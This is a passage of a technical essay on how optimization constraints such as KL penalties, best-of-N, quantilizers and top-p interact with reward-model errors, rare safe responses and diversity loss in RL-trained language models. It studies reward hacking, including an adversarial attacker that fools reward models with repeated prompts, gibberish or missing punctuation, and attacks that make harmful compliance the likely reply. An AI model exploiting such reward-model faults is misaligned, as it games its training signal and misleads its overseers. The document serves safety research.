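Bounded rewards also prevent the heavy-tailed hack. If no score can exceed 100, returning the highest-scoring response once in 1,000 answers adds at most about 0.1 to the average. The limit has to apply to each score, because Kwa and colleagues show that limiting only the average creates an incentive to minimize divergence and give up true reward. They also warn that clipping can distort a reward whose large values are real. A trading program trained on clipped profits would be penalized no more for a huge loss than for a loss at the limit.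 Bounded rewards don't help against Cohen and colleagues' problem, since both their theorem and their experiment already use rewards between 0 and 1.

Another option is to correct the reward model's overestimates. Xu and colleagues found that training with a KL penalty gave a much better policy than training without one when they used an ordinary reward model, but that training without the penalty was better when they used their pessimistic reward model.

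Stopping early limits the damage only if developers know when to stop. In the silent teacher experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually preferred the 10-nat agents to the 20-nat ones, but it preferred the base model to both, so even 10 nats was too far. With heavy-tailed errors, the KL divergence can stay near zero while proxy reward grows very large, so developers can't rely on it to decide when to stop.

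For best-of-N, *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) offers a rough estimate of where accuracy turns down. It assumes that scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers, and μ_w and σ_w for wrong ones. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

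N = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ).

Suppose correct answers score one point higher on average than wrong ones, and their scores have a standard deviation of 1. The turning point is about 3,000 samples if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.25, but about 7 if it is 1.5. These numbers differ from prompt to prompt, and a developer would need answers marked as right or wrong to estimate them.

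## Safe responses the constraint rules out

Constraints also fail when they keep a search away from a response that is better and safer than any familiar one. Best-of-N, quantilizers and divergence penalties cannot distinguish a good response from a bad one with the same score and base probability. Yu and colleagues' caution method and Dai and colleagues' BSPO measure familiarity differently, so they reject different responses, but neither measures whether an unfamiliar response is good.

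### The arithmetic of rare safe responses

Suppose the base model gives a safe and useful answer to a risky request once in 10,000 attempts, counting every wording of that answer. The chance that N samples include it is 1 − 0.9999^N, which is 0.6% for N = 64. Reaching a 95% chance takes about 30,000 samples. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 makes any response at most 100 times as likely as it is under the base model, so it returns this one at most 1% of the time, however many samples it draws.

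| Base probability of the safe answer | Chance that 64 samples include it | Samples for a 95% chance | Most a quantilizer with q = 0.01 can return it | Score advantage needed for a 50% share under a KL penalty, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 300 | 100% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.2% | 3,000 | 10% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 30,000 | 1% | 9.2 |
| 1 in a million | 0.006% | 3 million | 0.01% | 13.8 |

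The last column assumes that all other responses have equal scores. The sampling columns are optimistic because the reward model must also score the drawn answer above the other samples, and its scores are least reliable on unusual text. In the one-in-10,000 case, Huang and colleagues' coverage bound implies that a reward error of only 0.01 could lower any selection rule's result by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1.

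The table would be the same for an equally rare harmful response, which is why the constraints protect against such responses.

### A refusal outside the top-p set

Under an attack like the one Qiu and colleagues used, the harmful continuation is the likely one. Suppose the four most likely next tokens continue the harmful answer, with probabilities of 0.50, 0.22, 0.12 and 0.08, and a token that would begin a refusal has 0.03. Top-p with p = 0.8 keeps only the first three, which add up to 0.84, so the refusal is unavailable at this step. Widening the beam doesn't help because the same cutoff applies to every branch.

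Plain sampling would do better here. If 64 samples reach this point without a top-p filter, the chance that at least one of them takes the refusal token is 86%. With the filter, the chance is zero however many samples the search draws.

The search may get another chance to choose a refusal later, since it recalculates the top-p set after every token. SAFFRON-1 avoided many harmful replies with p = 0.8, so it must often have been able to reach a refusal. But each compliant token can also make the next one more likely and keep refusals outside the set. By definition, top-p can exclude a refusal with a 3% probability, but no one has measured how often this happens or how many of the remaining harmful replies it explains.

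Training with a KL penalty can't restore an option that the base model's distribution excludes completely, because the optimal policy only reweights the base probabilities. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (Deng, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proves that adding a reward for varied output doesn't change this. If that reward has the same weight as the KL penalty, the optimum depends on the square root of each base probability. A response with a probability of 1 in 10,000 then starts with a relative weight of 1 in 100, but a response with a probability of zero stays at zero. Only a filter such as top-p or a token mask creates exact zeros.

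### Replies in other languages

If the reward model's training data contain no Thai, SAFFRON-1's mask prevents the search from replying in Thai. The mask should have less effect on languages that share the Latin alphabet, because the search can often spell their words with short tokens that also occur in English, although the mask might block common whole-word tokens.

Combining the mask with top-p could make this worse. When a user writes in Thai, the base model may put nearly all of its next-token probability on Thai tokens. Top-p would then keep only those tokens, and the mask would set all their scores to minus infinity. The search would have no valid candidate left, and its next step would depend on how the code handles ties.

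This too is an inference. The closest measurement is LeVine and colleagues' translation test, in which the reward model kept about 70% of its advantage over guessing on translated summaries. If that is typical, a complete block discards scores that are less accurate than usual but still useful. Thai or Amharic might be harder for the reward model than the three European languages in that test.

### Familiar refusals and unusual answers

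Someone who finds a rusting tin of a banned pesticide in a shed might ask a chatbot how to get rid of it. A stock refusal would be safe, but a better answer would explain how to keep the tin sealed, what not to mix with it and who collects such waste. Suppose the base model gives the refusal 30% of the time and the detailed answer 0.1% of the time. Under a KL penalty with β = 1, the detailed answer must score 5.7 points higher than the refusal to become as common. A reward model trained mostly on refusals of dangerous requests is unlikely to score it that much higher.

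No experiment has yet tested this case directly. In Qiu and colleagues' comparison of refusals, most of DeepAlign's replies began with the same sentence, which shows that safety training can produce stock wording. But every request was harmful, so the comparison couldn't show that a constraint displaced better answers.

### Measured losses on problems with checkable answers

Mathematics and programming allow better measurements, because a program can check whether an answer is correct even when it is unusual. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), such a program supplies the reward. Many RLVR experiments use no explicit constraint, but the model learns only from its own samples, so an answer it almost never writes is hard to reinforce. The base model's output distribution therefore acts as a loose support constraint.

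The usual measure is pass@k, the proportion of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time, as in this invented example with two problems:

| | Chance of solving A in one attempt | Chance of solving B in one attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

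Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them, often within tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts.

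With enough attempts, a model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of its 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Lucky guesses therefore don't explain the base model's success on these problems.

They also argue that the trained model's solutions were already likely under the base model, which would mean training had found nothing new. Their evidence for this is weaker, because they compared probabilities on only two competition problems.

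More recent experiments confirm the loss. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight samples per problem and no KL penalty. With REINFORCE, a basic training algorithm, pass@256 fell from 78.5% to 68.7% on OlympiadBench and from 80.9% to 72.4% on Minerva. It also fell from 53.3% to 50.0% on the 2025 AIME competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so the drop is one problem.

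Much of the drop in pass@256 came after pass@1 had nearly stopped improving. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on OlympiadBench and Minerva rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

### Does longer training escape the base model?

NVIDIA's training method ProRL is the best-known reply to Yue and colleagues. It trains for much longer, keeps a KL penalty and periodically resets the reference model. Its developers argue that the losses occur mainly in subjects where the base model was already well trained, and that reinforcement learning can substantially extend what a model can do in other subjects.

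Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA, tested this in *The Invisible Leash?* by comparing ProRL and other trained models with their starting models, question by question. They drew thousands of samples for most questions, up to 16,384 for some puzzles, and counted a question as solved if at least one sample was correct.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained in training | Lost in training | Solved by neither |
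|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL 1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron 7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1 7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron 14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4 Reasoning Plus 14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |

Every model lost more questions than it gained. ProRL gained 48, only nine of them in mathematics, so its developers were partly right about where new abilities appear. But even outside mathematics, it gained 39 questions and lost 113.

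The losses are small compared with the improvement in reliability. On one graph-colouring puzzle, ProRL raised the single-attempt success rate from 12% to 96%, and the base and trained models both solved every instance within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting animals' legs, it raised the single-attempt rate from 4% to 28%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%. The trained model is better on both puzzles for someone who takes one answer, but the base model is better on the second for a large search with a reliable checker.

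A correct solution may be within the base model's support even if the model never produces it in testing. If none of 8,192 samples is correct, the true success rate could still be as high as one in 2,700 at 95% confidence. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that sampling measures only what a model can reach in practice. Such experiments therefore cannot show that training found a solution the base model could never have written.

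The same limitation affects Chen and colleagues' argument that training extends a model's abilities. They tracked problems that the base model had failed 256 times and found that some became solvable early in training, although the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. But a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, so some of the new solutions may have been rare ones that training made common. They are still right on the narrower point that a fall in the total number of solvable problems doesn't rule out gains on individual ones.

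*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) describes how ordinary sharpening could produce what looks like a new ability. If a solution needs 20 steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time, it succeeds about once in 27,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 12% of the time. The model now regularly solves a problem that would have looked impossible in a test with a few hundred samples, without having learned any new kind of step.

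*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that have no measurable role in reasoning at the first few checkpoints but a clear one by the end of training. It interprets them as reasoning behaviours that training built from scratch. But a feature that is too weak to measure at first may still be present, so this evidence has the same weakness as counting unsolved problems. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) cites a proof by Foster and colleagues that in many cases reinforcement learning can succeed only if the base model already covers the desired answers well.

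### Why the rare answers disappear

Deng and colleagues attribute the losses to the KL penalty, which ties the trained model to the base model's support. The penalty can't be the whole cause, because Yue and colleagues saw the losses in training without it, as did Chen and colleagues. Deng and colleagues' results also count against a strict limit. On competition problems that their base models never solved, models trained with the ordinary penalty solved between 12.5% and 25% within 1,024 attempts. Choosing problems on which the base model scored zero favours any model compared with it, but a strict limit would have kept these scores at zero too.

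The optimum under a KL penalty should in fact make rare correct answers more common. If correct answers earn one point and wrong ones nothing, a base success rate of 1% rises to 60% at β = 0.2. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, points this out and traces the losses to the small number of samples that training draws. A group of eight wrong answers teaches GRPO almost nothing about that problem:

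| Base model's success rate | Chance that a group of eight contains no correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98.4% |
| 1% | 92.3% |
| 5% | 66.3% |
| 10% | 43.0% |

Updates from easier problems change the parameters that all problems share and make the model's output less varied. The probability of a rare correct answer can fall to almost zero before training samples it. If a safe response had a probability of 1 in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups of sampled responses would not include it.

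Zhou's idealized mathematical model assumes that training eventually converges on either the correct or the incorrect kind of answer, depending on whether the correct kind was common enough at the start. Zhou does not claim that GRPO must behave this way. In his experiments, keeping the language model close to the base model on problems where correct answers were rare preserved many of those answers. So staying close to the base model can preserve a rare good response as well as rule it out.

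The evidence on ordinary KL penalties is less consistent. When Yue and colleagues added one with a weight of 0.001, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@128 fell well below the result without a penalty. A weight that small barely affects the optimum, so the drop probably comes from the path training took. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that a KL penalty preserves variety but somewhat lowers training accuracy. It also reports that the penalty helps if the base model is already capable but can hinder learning if the model is weak.

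### Loss of variety beyond correct answers

A model's answers can also become less varied while it still solves the same problems. Nicolicioiu and colleagues show this for self-distillation, in which a model learns to match a copy of itself that is given a correct solution. The copy is more likely to produce answers that resemble that solution, which is usually a common one. In a toy problem with two equally good groups of actions, self-distillation converged on one group at every strength of KL penalty, whereas GRPO kept both with any penalty above zero.

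They also trained a small language model to find paths through graphs in which some valid routes were shorter than others. The self-distilled model did well on similar graphs but failed completely when they removed a link from the routes to one of the two targets, because it had learned only the easy routes. An attacker who blocks a safety system's usual way of declining a request would create a comparable change, though nobody has run that experiment.

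Developers who monitor only token-level entropy may not notice such losses, and could conclude that a model is still exploring when it keeps reaching the same few answers. Wu and colleagues found that some trained models chose their tokens less predictably on average than before training, while their final answers became more uniform. Nicolicioiu and colleagues also found that the variety of individual tokens was a poor guide to the variety of strategies.

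The measurement closest to a safety-critical task comes from medical diagnosis. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained Qwen3-8B on descriptions of patients for whom several diagnoses were plausible. After ordinary reinforcement learning, three separate samples often repeated a diagnosis, and their diversity score was 0.62, where 1 means all three differ. A model trained to list three diagnoses at once scored 1.00 for diversity. It also covered the plausible diagnoses better, scoring 0.79 compared with 0.62 for the ordinary model, but its first diagnosis was less accurate, at 42% compared with 50%. The main results don't include an untrained model sampled one diagnosis at a time, so they don't show how much of the repetition the training caused.

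The range of opinions a model expresses can also narrow. *Beyond Reverse KL* (2023) cites a finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained on human feedback with a KL penalty expressed a limited range of political views.

### How far the results apply to safety

The sampling arithmetic applies to any kind of response, as does the problem of small groups that contain no good example. The measured losses are unlikely to be the same size in other settings, because most of these experiments trained models with 1 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, and Yue and colleagues included no safety tasks.

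A safety search also has no equivalent of the answer checker. In mathematics, one correct solution among 8,192 is useful because a program can identify it. A safety search has to rely on a learned reward model, which may score a harmful answer above the rare safe one, so pass@k overstates what the search could gain from a more varied base model.

For many requests, less variety is desirable. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k answers is correct, but a model that answers many users has to be safe every time. If 99% of a model's replies to a harmful request are safe, the chance that 256 independent replies are all safe is only 8%. Training that makes refusals more reliable improves safety even if it eliminates thousands of unusual replies. Refusals are also easier to find than proofs, because a harmful request usually has many acceptable refusals, while a hard problem may have only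 a few workable solutions.

The results are therefore most relevant when the common responses are all poor. This can happen when a successful attack makes compliance the typical response. It also happens with the pesticide question, where refusing is safe but leaves the person with a hazard.

### Whether the cost is worth paying

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) judge that limiting how strongly a system optimizes would significantly reduce its performance, and they don't expect the benefit to justify the loss. They see more promise in training on short horizons with an overseer's approval as the reward, which gives a model less opportunity to plan a reward hack over many steps. Their judgement concerns priorities for very capable systems and isn't based on a comparison of the constraints discussed here. They also write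 that most of the alternative designs they consider still need testing in frontier systems to find out how much performance each one loses in exchange for safety.

How much the constraint reduces response quality depends on the reward model, as Coste and colleagues' comparison of ensembles with single models showed. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how bad an error would be. In the earlier example with an excellent answer and a rare bad one, going from best-of-100 to best-of-1,000 raised the chance of the excellent answer from 9.5% to 63%. That answer was worth 5 points more than an ordinary one, so the average gain was about 2.7 points. The chance of the bad response rose from 0.01% to 0.1%. The larger search is therefore worthwhile unless the bad response does more than about 3,000 points of harm, or 600 times the benefit of an excellent answer. A poor film recommendation does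 far less harm than that, but instructions that help someone make a weapon, or an agent's decision to delete a hospital's records, could easily do more.

Shah and colleagues themselves make a related argument for precaution, writing that developers must decide how to prevent harms severe enough to affect humanity as a whole before observing them. By that argument, a loss of average performance isn't enough reason to reject limits on optimization, though the argument doesn't commit them to such limits, since other precautions might reduce performance less.

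Developers will be tempted to loosen the constraint. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theoretical essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, describes a quantilizer's setting as a knob that seems to improve performance while increasing the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning. Ordinary tests reveal the improvement at once, but a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of missing a harm that occurs once in 10,000. The essay also raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from. Under an attack like Qiu and colleagues', a developer who keeps the search close to the base model loses the rare safe answers and gets little protection in return.

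## Widening the permitted region

Developers can let a search go further from familiar text if they have reason to trust the reward scores there. The best evidence is new judgements of responses from the wider region. Some methods loosen the constraint without new judgements, which is safe only if the reward is already reliable there.

### Judging what the search finds

The basic method is a loop:

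1. Search under the current constraint and take a sample of the results.
2. Have people, or a reliable automatic check, judge the sampled responses.
3. Retrain the reward model on the old and new judgements together.
4. Loosen the constraint around the newly judged responses and search again.

How step 4 works depends on the constraint. Adding judged Thai dialogues would unblock Thai tokens in SAFFRON-1's mask, even in contexts that the dialogues don't cover. BSPO's supported region expands automatically when developers retrain the reward model. New judgements alone don't change a KL penalty, so developers also have to lower its weight or replace the base model.

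Judging what a search returns exposes errors much faster than judging random samples. Suppose ten prompts are each like the earlier example, where one response in 1,000 is bad but gets the highest score. Judges who look at one random sample per prompt have a 1% chance of seeing at least one bad response, compared with 99% if they look at the winner of a best-of-512 search for each prompt.

Each round takes judges' time, and the search has to wait for them. Under Aouad and colleagues' formula, ten times as many comparisons justify loosening the constraint by only about 2.3 nats. But their model treats the rewards of different responses as unrelated, whereas in practice a judgement on one response can correct the scores of many similar ones. Well-chosen judgements should therefore justify a looser constraint than the formula implies. If judges mistake a fluent wrong answer for a good one, however,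 the next reward model will favour answers like it, and the looser constraint will let the search find more of them.

### Small edits and repeated tests

*Improved Off-policy Reinforcement Learning in Biological Sequence Design* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) applies this loop to DNA, RNA and proteins. A generative model generates sequences of nucleotides or amino acids, and a fast proxy model estimates how well each would work. In practice, a laboratory would test the best candidates, but the paper's experiments use recorded measurements or computer models instead.

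Each of ten rounds works as follows:

1. Train the proxy on every sequence tested so far.
2. Pick tested sequences, favouring those with high measured scores, and mask each position with probability δ.
3. Have the generative model fill in the masked positions, and train it on the results and on tested sequences. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.
4. Use the same masking procedure to produce 128 new sequences, test them and add the results to the data.

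The search therefore stays within a few edits of something already tested. With δ = 0.05, it masks about 12 of the 238 positions in green fluorescent protein. The allowance shrinks where the proxy is unsure:

δ(x) = δ₀ − λ · (uncertainty of the proxy on x).

Here x is the tested sequence that the search starts from, and negative values count as zero. An ensemble or dropout provides the uncertainty estimate. Kim and colleagues choose λ so that the search masks about one fewer position when uncertainty is average. For a protein with five times the average uncertainty, it masks about 7 positions instead of 12.

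A task with DNA sequences of length eight shows why the limit helps. Experiments have measured the true scores of all 65,536 possible sequences, so the researchers could check the proxy on every one. They trained it on 1,024 sequences close to one another. The proxy was accurate on those, but its correlation with the true scores fell sharply as sequences got farther from the training set.

The strength of the limit made a large difference on a difficult version of the fluorescent protein task, with 15 rounds of 256 tests. The table gives the median normalized score of the best 128 sequences. LatProtRL is an earlier method.

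| Search | Positions masked, on average | Medium task | Hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit (δ = 1) | All | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| δ = 0.05 | About 12 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| δ = 0.01 | About 2 | 1.06 | 0.86 |
| LatProtRL | – | 0.93 | 0.85 |

Kim and colleagues recommend 0.05 as a default for proteins, but here that setting did worse than LatProtRL, and only the much stricter setting did better. The right limit evidently depends on how good the starting data are, since this task starts from low-scoring sequences far from the best ones. The "true" fluorescence values come from a trained model, so the search could be exploiting that model's errors.

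A search with a tight limit in each round can still move further from the starting data over successive rounds, because each round can start from the sequences tested in the previous one. In an antimicrobial peptide design task, the limited search ended with sequences that differed more from the starting data than those from the unlimited search (novelty scores of 23.6 and 19.2). Their average quality was also slightly higher (0.938 compared with 0.919), but they were somewhat less varied.

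Language would need a different measure of distance. Adding one "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, just as one mutation can disable a protein, so limiting the number of edits makes the proxy more reliable only on average. The tests in each round catch the exceptions.

### Searching for bad responses on purpose

Developers can also look for the reward model's errors before a search exploits them. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian et al., 2025) trains a language model to attack a reward model by writing responses that the reward model scores highly but a second one scores very low.

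After putting both reward models on a common scale, they give the attacker a reward of

target's score − λ · second model's score

if the target scores the response above its average for ordinary responses to the same prompt. Otherwise the attacker gets a much lower reward. They tried λ values of 8, 10 and 12. With λ = 10 and an average of 0, a response that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while one that scores 2 on both earns −18. Once a response is above the target's average, the attacker therefore gains most by making it look terrible to the second model.

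The attacks worked on three large reward models that ranked near the top of a standard benchmark. An attack succeeds when the target model scores the attacker's response higher than an ordinary one, but a judge prefers the ordinary one. Four people judged 50 pairs of responses per method, and two language models judged 128.

| Target | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B | Example of a rewarded fault |
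|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Gibberish inside a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

An older kind of attack, which replaces words with synonyms, succeeded in 13% to 20% of cases with human judges. Training a language model for too long against the target succeeded in 18% to 24% of cases, because the responses were often good despite odd formatting.

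To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues kept the attacks that the target scored above average and that caused unusually strong disagreement between the two reward models. They paired each attack with an ordinary response and labeled the ordinary one as better. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data, trained a new reward model from scratch, then attacked the new model and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

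In runs on real preference data, the repaired reward model kept the language model better than its starting point for two to three times as many training steps as an ordinary reward model did. In a separate test with a larger reward model as the judge, the best true reward rose only slightly, so the main gain was protection against later decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours instead of 224. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made results worse, possibly because the attacks resemble one another.

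Nobody judges the added pairs, which saves labour but introduces errors. If attacks succeeded in training at the 79% rate seen with the largest target, about a fifth of the labels would be wrong or arbitrary. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method also can't find a fault that both reward models share.

The added pairs train the reward model only to recognize unusual responses that are bad, so the method makes a wider region safer to search but does not help the model recognize the rare good responses there. When attacks stop working, developers know only that one kind of attacker can no longer find faults in the reward model.

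### Moving the reference model

Reference resets, which replace the base model in the KL penalty with the latest checkpoint, also widen the permitted region. Each new round of training starts with no penalty for the changes already made, so the model can reach responses that the original penalty would have kept rare.

In the earlier example, the reward model scores a one-in-a-million bad response 17 points above all others. With β = 4, one round of training leaves this response very rare, but further rounds are dangerous because each multiplies its odds by another 70. The table assumes that every round reaches its optimum.

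| Round | Share of bad response | Divergence from previous checkpoint, in nats | Divergence from original base model, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.007% | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| 2 | 0.5% | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 96% | 1.2 | 13.1 |

A rule that approved any step of up to 1.5 nats would approve all four. Without the bad response, the same four rounds would raise the probability of the excellent answer in that example, which scores 8, from 0.1% to 13%. Moving the reference raises the probability of any high-scoring response, good or bad.

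The KL divergence from the original model can also grow faster than the sum of the per-round divergences. If scores are normally distributed and each round moves the model 0.5 nats from the last checkpoint, the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of rounds, reaching 50 nats after ten rounds rather than 5.

Resets can work well, but they don't check whether the reward model is still accurate near the new reference. Developers could check this by judging samples before each reset. After the second round in the table, 1,000 samples would have a 99% chance of including the bad response, while 100 would have a 39% chance. If developers found it, they could correct the reward model before the response became common. They could also keep a second, looser limit on distance from the original model, so that they can track the total drift.

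### Reversing the KL divergence

The usual penalty is reverse KL, KL(new‖base). Deng and colleagues' method, RAPO, instead uses forward KL, KL(base‖new), which penalizes the new model for no longer producing what the base model produced.

Suppose response C earns a reward of 1, all other responses earn 0, and the penalty has a weight of 0.2. If the base model never writes C, reverse KL keeps it at zero. Under forward KL, giving C a share c costs something only because it leaves 1 − c for the familiar responses. The objective, apart from a constant, is

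c + 0.2 · ln(1 − c),

which is highest at c = 0.8. The same calculation for other base probabilities gives:

| Base model's probability for C | Share of C with reverse KL | Share of C with forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 82% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 80% |

Forward KL is almost unaffected by how rare C was. It preserves some of the familiar responses but gives little protection if C's reward is wrong. Deng and colleagues therefore rely on the reward being right. They use an automatic check that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and they say they avoid a learned reward model because of reward hacking.

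The table shows what is optimal, but training may not find it. RAPO samples its training responses from the current model, so it can't reinforce C until that model happens to generate it. The objective includes a bonus for varied output, which helps the model reach C.

RAPO also flattens the base model's probabilities before comparing the new model with them, and flattens them more after a wrong answer. It raises each token's probability to a power between 0 and 1 and rescales. In one version, the power is 1/(2.2 − reward), or 0.45 for a wrong answer and 0.83 for a correct one. If two tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10%, these become 73% and 27% after a wrong answer, but 86% and 14% after a correct one. This gives the new model more freedom to depart from the base model's usual choices when they led to a wrong answer.

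Deng and colleagues trained two Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. The table gives pass@1024 on two years of the AIME competition.

| Method | 3B model, 2024 | 3B model, 2025 | 7B model, 2024 | 7B model, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 64.6% | 60.0% | 77.7% | 64.6% |
| Reverse KL | 65.6% | 64.6% | 74.4% | 65.7% |
| Forward KL only | 66.1% | 70.6% | 68.8% | 80.0% |
| Forward KL and flattening | 63.0% | 65.3% | 80.9% | 71.4% |

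Compared with reverse KL, forward KL alone raised the 7B model's result by 14 points on the 2025 problems but lowered it by 6 on the 2024 problems. The full method did better than reverse KL in three of the four columns. Each competition has about 30 problems, so one problem is worth more than 3 points, and most of the gaps are one or two problems. The largest improvements the paper highlights for the 7B model come from different versions of the method in different years.

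The 7B model's gains were larger on problems that its base model failed 2,048 times. The full method solved 35% of these in 2024 and 48% in 2025, compared with 25% and 17% for reverse KL. Deng and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when a user can draw only a few samples.

It is unclear how much of this comes from the direction of the penalty. The paper lists a penalty weight of 0.001. At that weight, one extra point of reward multiplies a response's odds by e^1,000 even under reverse KL, so neither penalty restricts the optimal model much. The published algorithm also replaces the reference model with the current model between stages of training. The paper does not report how often this happened or how far the final models were from the original model.

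### Setting the strictness for each prompt

Best-of-Tails leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts how strongly selection favours high scores. Hsu and colleagues reason that selection should strongly favour high-scoring responses when they are rare, but less so when many responses score close to the maximum, because further gains in score are then more likely to be errors.

For each prompt, the program draws N responses and puts their scores on a scale from 0 to 1. It then takes the K highest, with K about √N, and calculates

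κ = average of ln( (1 − s) / (1 − r) ),

where r is each of those K scores and s is the next score below them. A larger κ calls for more caution. The program converts it to a number between 1 and 2,

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀),

and selects a response with probability proportional to

(1 + (α − 1) · r/λ)^(1/(α − 1)).

Near α = 1, this weight is close to the exponential weight used in soft best-of-N. At α = 2, it grows linearly, as it does under a χ² penalty.

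Suppose K is 2, κ₀ is 0.1, and the top three scores are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Then κ is 1.04 and α is 1.91. With λ = 0.1, the response scoring 0.9 is about 1.5 times as likely to be selected as the one scoring 0.6. Under soft best-of-N, it would be 20 times as likely. If the top scores were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.46, α would fall to 1.36.

The calculation uses only scores, so the program would be equally cautious whether the response scoring 0.9 was a mistake or the only correct answer. Hsu and colleagues also set κ₀ to the median κ across prompts, so half the prompts always get an α above 1.5, however good the reward model is. Developers can use the method to identify which prompts need more caution than others, but they still need judged examples to decide how much caution is right overall.

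The experiments tested three language models on mathematics and science questions and a fourth on open-ended instructions, pairing each with four reward models and drawing up to 1,024 samples. Best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically lost true reward at large N, while the fixed χ² rule stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails beat both kinds of rule for Mistral-7B with Gemma-RM on competition mathematics. In other combinations it only matched the better one, which was best-of-N for Llama-3-3B with Llama-RM on multiple-choice questions and the χ² rule for Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-RM on school mathematics. This is still useful because the better rule isn't known in advance. Hsu and colleagues warn that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 samples and can mislead when scores form several clusters.

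### When to seek out uncertainty

Pessimism subtracts uncertainty from a score. An optimistic search adds it:

optimistic score = predicted reward + c · uncertainty.

Kim and colleagues use this rule to train the model that proposes sequences for testing, with c = 1 for RNA and proteins. Their search makes fewer edits when the proxy's prediction for the starting sequence is uncertain, but among the sequences it can reach, it favours those with uncertain predictions. Without the limit on edits, an optimistic search would waste tests on the most uncertain sequences overall, which are probably useless and far from any data.

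It makes sense to be optimistic when choosing a response to test and pessimistic when choosing one to send to a user. In the earlier example, the risky response had a score of 8 and an uncertainty of 3, and the safer one had a score of 6 and an uncertainty of 0.5. With a weight of 1 on uncertainty, the optimistic scores are 11 and 6.5, so the risky response goes to a judge. The pessimistic scores are 5 and 5.5, so the safer response goes to the user.

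The judgement then improves later answers. Suppose the risky response's true reward is normally distributed around 8 with a standard deviation of 3, and the safer one is worth exactly 6. A pessimistic program without a judge returns the safer response and gets 6. If a judge first measures the risky response accurately, the program can return whichever is better, for an average reward of about 8.5. The risky response has a 25% chance of being worse than the safer one, but in that case only the judge sees it.

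Disagreement between reward models also seems more useful for choosing which responses to examine than for ranking ordinary ones. Bukharin and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.05) between disagreement and true quality among ordinary responses, but a strong negative one (−0.70) among the attacker's responses. Subtracting disagreement from every ordinary response's score may therefore mostly add noise, but very high disagreement is a good reason to examine a response.

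Seeking out uncertain options is safe only if testing them does no harm. A judge can read a dangerous answer without acting on it, but an agent may have to carry out an action to learn its result. Agents should therefore explore optimistically only in a simulation or where people can undo their actions.
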